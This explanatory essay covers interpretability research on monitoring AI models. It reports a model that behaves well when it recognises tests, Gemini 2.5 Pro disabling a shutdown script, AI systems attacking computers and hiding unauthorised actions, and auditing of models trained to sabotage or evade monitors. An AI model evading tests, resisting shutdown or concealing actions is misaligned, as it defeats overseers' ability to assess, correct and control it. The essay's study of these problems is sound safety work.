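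The point about length is a good argument against complete explanations but a weaker one against checks. Whether a model believes it is being tested is a yes-or-no question, and researchers can use a tool to answer it while most of the model remains unexplained. The point about rare cases is harder to rebut, since a model might misbehave only in circumstances nobody thought to try.

Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to study models' internals through representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that track a property such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. Hendrycks had helped develop this approach. He and Amodei both expected to find useful information inside the model, but they disagreed about whether researchers have to understand the small parts first.

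### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025 the DeepMind team moved towards Hendrycks's side of that argument. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they were no longer aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely, because they were disappointed with progress. Dictionary learning left errors that showed no sign of going away, and backup components made ablation results hard to trust. Most techniques also struggled with models that write long chains of reasoning and act over many steps. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviours worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially valued results within two to five years in case very powerful AI comes early.

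In 2024 the team judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. It later regretted this, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. It now uses proxy tasks, which are measurable tests on current models that track progress towards a safety goal. Researchers start with the simplest method and try complicated ones only if it fails.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well on them. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to get a direction $v$ for awareness of being tested, and subtracted some multiple of it while the model ran:

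$$x' = x - \alpha v$$

The misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this one, which took two prompts to make. The 8% is not an exact measure of what the model would do outside tests, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness and can have side effects.

In another of the team's cases, simple methods were enough without access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

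Comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* criticised the change from both directions. One commenter doubted that research planned around results within ten years leads to deep discoveries, much as Ngo had argued in 2023, and complained that "everyone sure seems to have given up". A reply argued that most progress comes from small steps. A long-standing critic of the field, who linked to Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The team still described complete reverse engineering as one bet among several.

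### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into readable components. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

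DeepMind's team had mainly been disappointed by its methods, while Lindsey stressed new demands on interpretability. One demand arises because models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. DeepMind could solve the shutdown case with little effort because Gemini's confusion appeared in its written reasoning. If a model doesn't write such things down, investigators will have to look at its activations.

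Real incidents also create a demand for explanations. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation prompted it. They can often answer these questions about a single event without a general account of how the model works.

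### The Jacobian lens

Monitors and investigators both need a quick way to read activations in the middle of a model. An older tool, the logit lens, treats a middle layer like the last one and converts its activations directly into word scores, as Geva and colleagues did with "Iron Man". This works badly in early layers, which represent information in a different form. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for that difference.

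Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream $x^{(l)}_t$ at layer $l$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the residual stream after the last layer, $x^{(L)}_s$, at that position and at later positions $s$. For small changes the effect is proportional to the cause, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts:

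$$J_l = \text{average over } s \ge t \text{ of } \frac{\partial x^{(L)}_s}{\partial x^{(l)}_t}$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_l$ and then apply the model's usual last steps, a rescaling and the matrix $W_U$ that produces token scores:

$$\text{lens}(x^{(l)}_t) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l\, x^{(l)}_t)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later.

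The averaging matters because an activation's effect on a single prompt can be misleading. If a prompt ends with "Is it Paris? Answer yes or no", a representation of Paris might mainly make the model more likely to say "yes". Across many prompts, its most consistent effect should be to make "Paris" more likely.

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which weren't in the prompt or the answer, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to appeal to the biases of reward models, the same kind of fault as in the hidden-objective audit.

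The lens finds only concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which are a small part of what it represents. The paper reports that a model can still speak fluently without these representations but struggles with more complex reasoning. That is reassuring for monitoring, because a plan to deceive people probably takes complex reasoning. But the basic version finds only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. A comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* adds that the lens finds a model's variables but reveals little about how the model computes them.

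How well the lens works may also depend on the model. The informal test *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the older logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In October 2026 Anthropic explained that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. Its improved version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor results.

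### What the laboratories conceded

Both laboratories have conceded much to the pessimists of 2023. They now choose projects partly by how soon the results could matter, which was the point of the argument from time. DeepMind's proxy tasks and comparisons with simple baselines are close to what Casper asked for. Neither laboratory still has a nearly complete explanation of a frontier model as its main goal.

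They have not conceded that studying internals is a waste of effort. Charbel-Raphaël had claimed that other methods usually do the same job better. The shutdown case supports him, but with Sonnet 4.5 the behavioural tests had stopped working, and changing the activations partly repaired them. The new priorities also don't show that full explanation is impossible, since a laboratory in a hurry might drop a project that would succeed in ten years. Two months before Lindsey's update, Cammarata wrote that the outlook for understanding networks may be far better than he had feared.

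The successes so far are also of the easier kind. As one sceptic said in 2023, finding evidence of deception may be much easier than showing that there is none. According to Wiblin, Nanda hopes that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, if other techniques fill the gaps. Suppose this means that a tool can see 90% of concepts and notices each of those on 90% of occasions. The chance of catching a particular dangerous thought that occurs on $n$ independent occasions is then

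$$0.9\,(1 - 0.1^n)$$

This is 81% for one occasion and 89% for two, and it never exceeds 90%, because repeated checks do not help with a concept the tool cannot detect. Training a model against the tool could lower these odds, as Yudkowsky had warned. One of Anthropic's risk reports lists interpretability as one of seven considerations behind the claim that a model could not undermine the company's assessment of it.

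### How to test whether partial explanation suffices

For a safety check, people need to know how often a tool misses a fault. The hidden-objective audit could not measure this, because all four teams studied the same model and knew that something was wrong with it. A better test would use many models, some with planted faults and some without, and auditors who do not know which are which. Only some auditors would have access to the models' internals, but all would have the same training data, time and computing power, so any difference in their results would come from that access.

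The number of models would have to be large. If the auditors find the fault in all of $n$ faulty models, the data still fit any miss rate $m$ for which

$$(1 - m)^n \ge 0.05$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 20 successes out of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 faulty models, which is realistic only if AI agents do most of the auditing, as they did in the benchmark of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

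The faults would also have to be hard to detect. In January 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether its pre-release audits can catch models trained to overtly sabotage the company. Harder cases would include models that behave well whenever they detect signs of a test, and models trained to evade the auditors' tool. Some faults should be new to the tool's developers, because a linear probe may be enough to detect familiar ones.

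Planted faults may still be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Researchers could check this by taking a model that caused a real incident and asking auditors who have not heard of the incident to look for the fault. The auditors should have no more time than the company had between training the model and releasing it.
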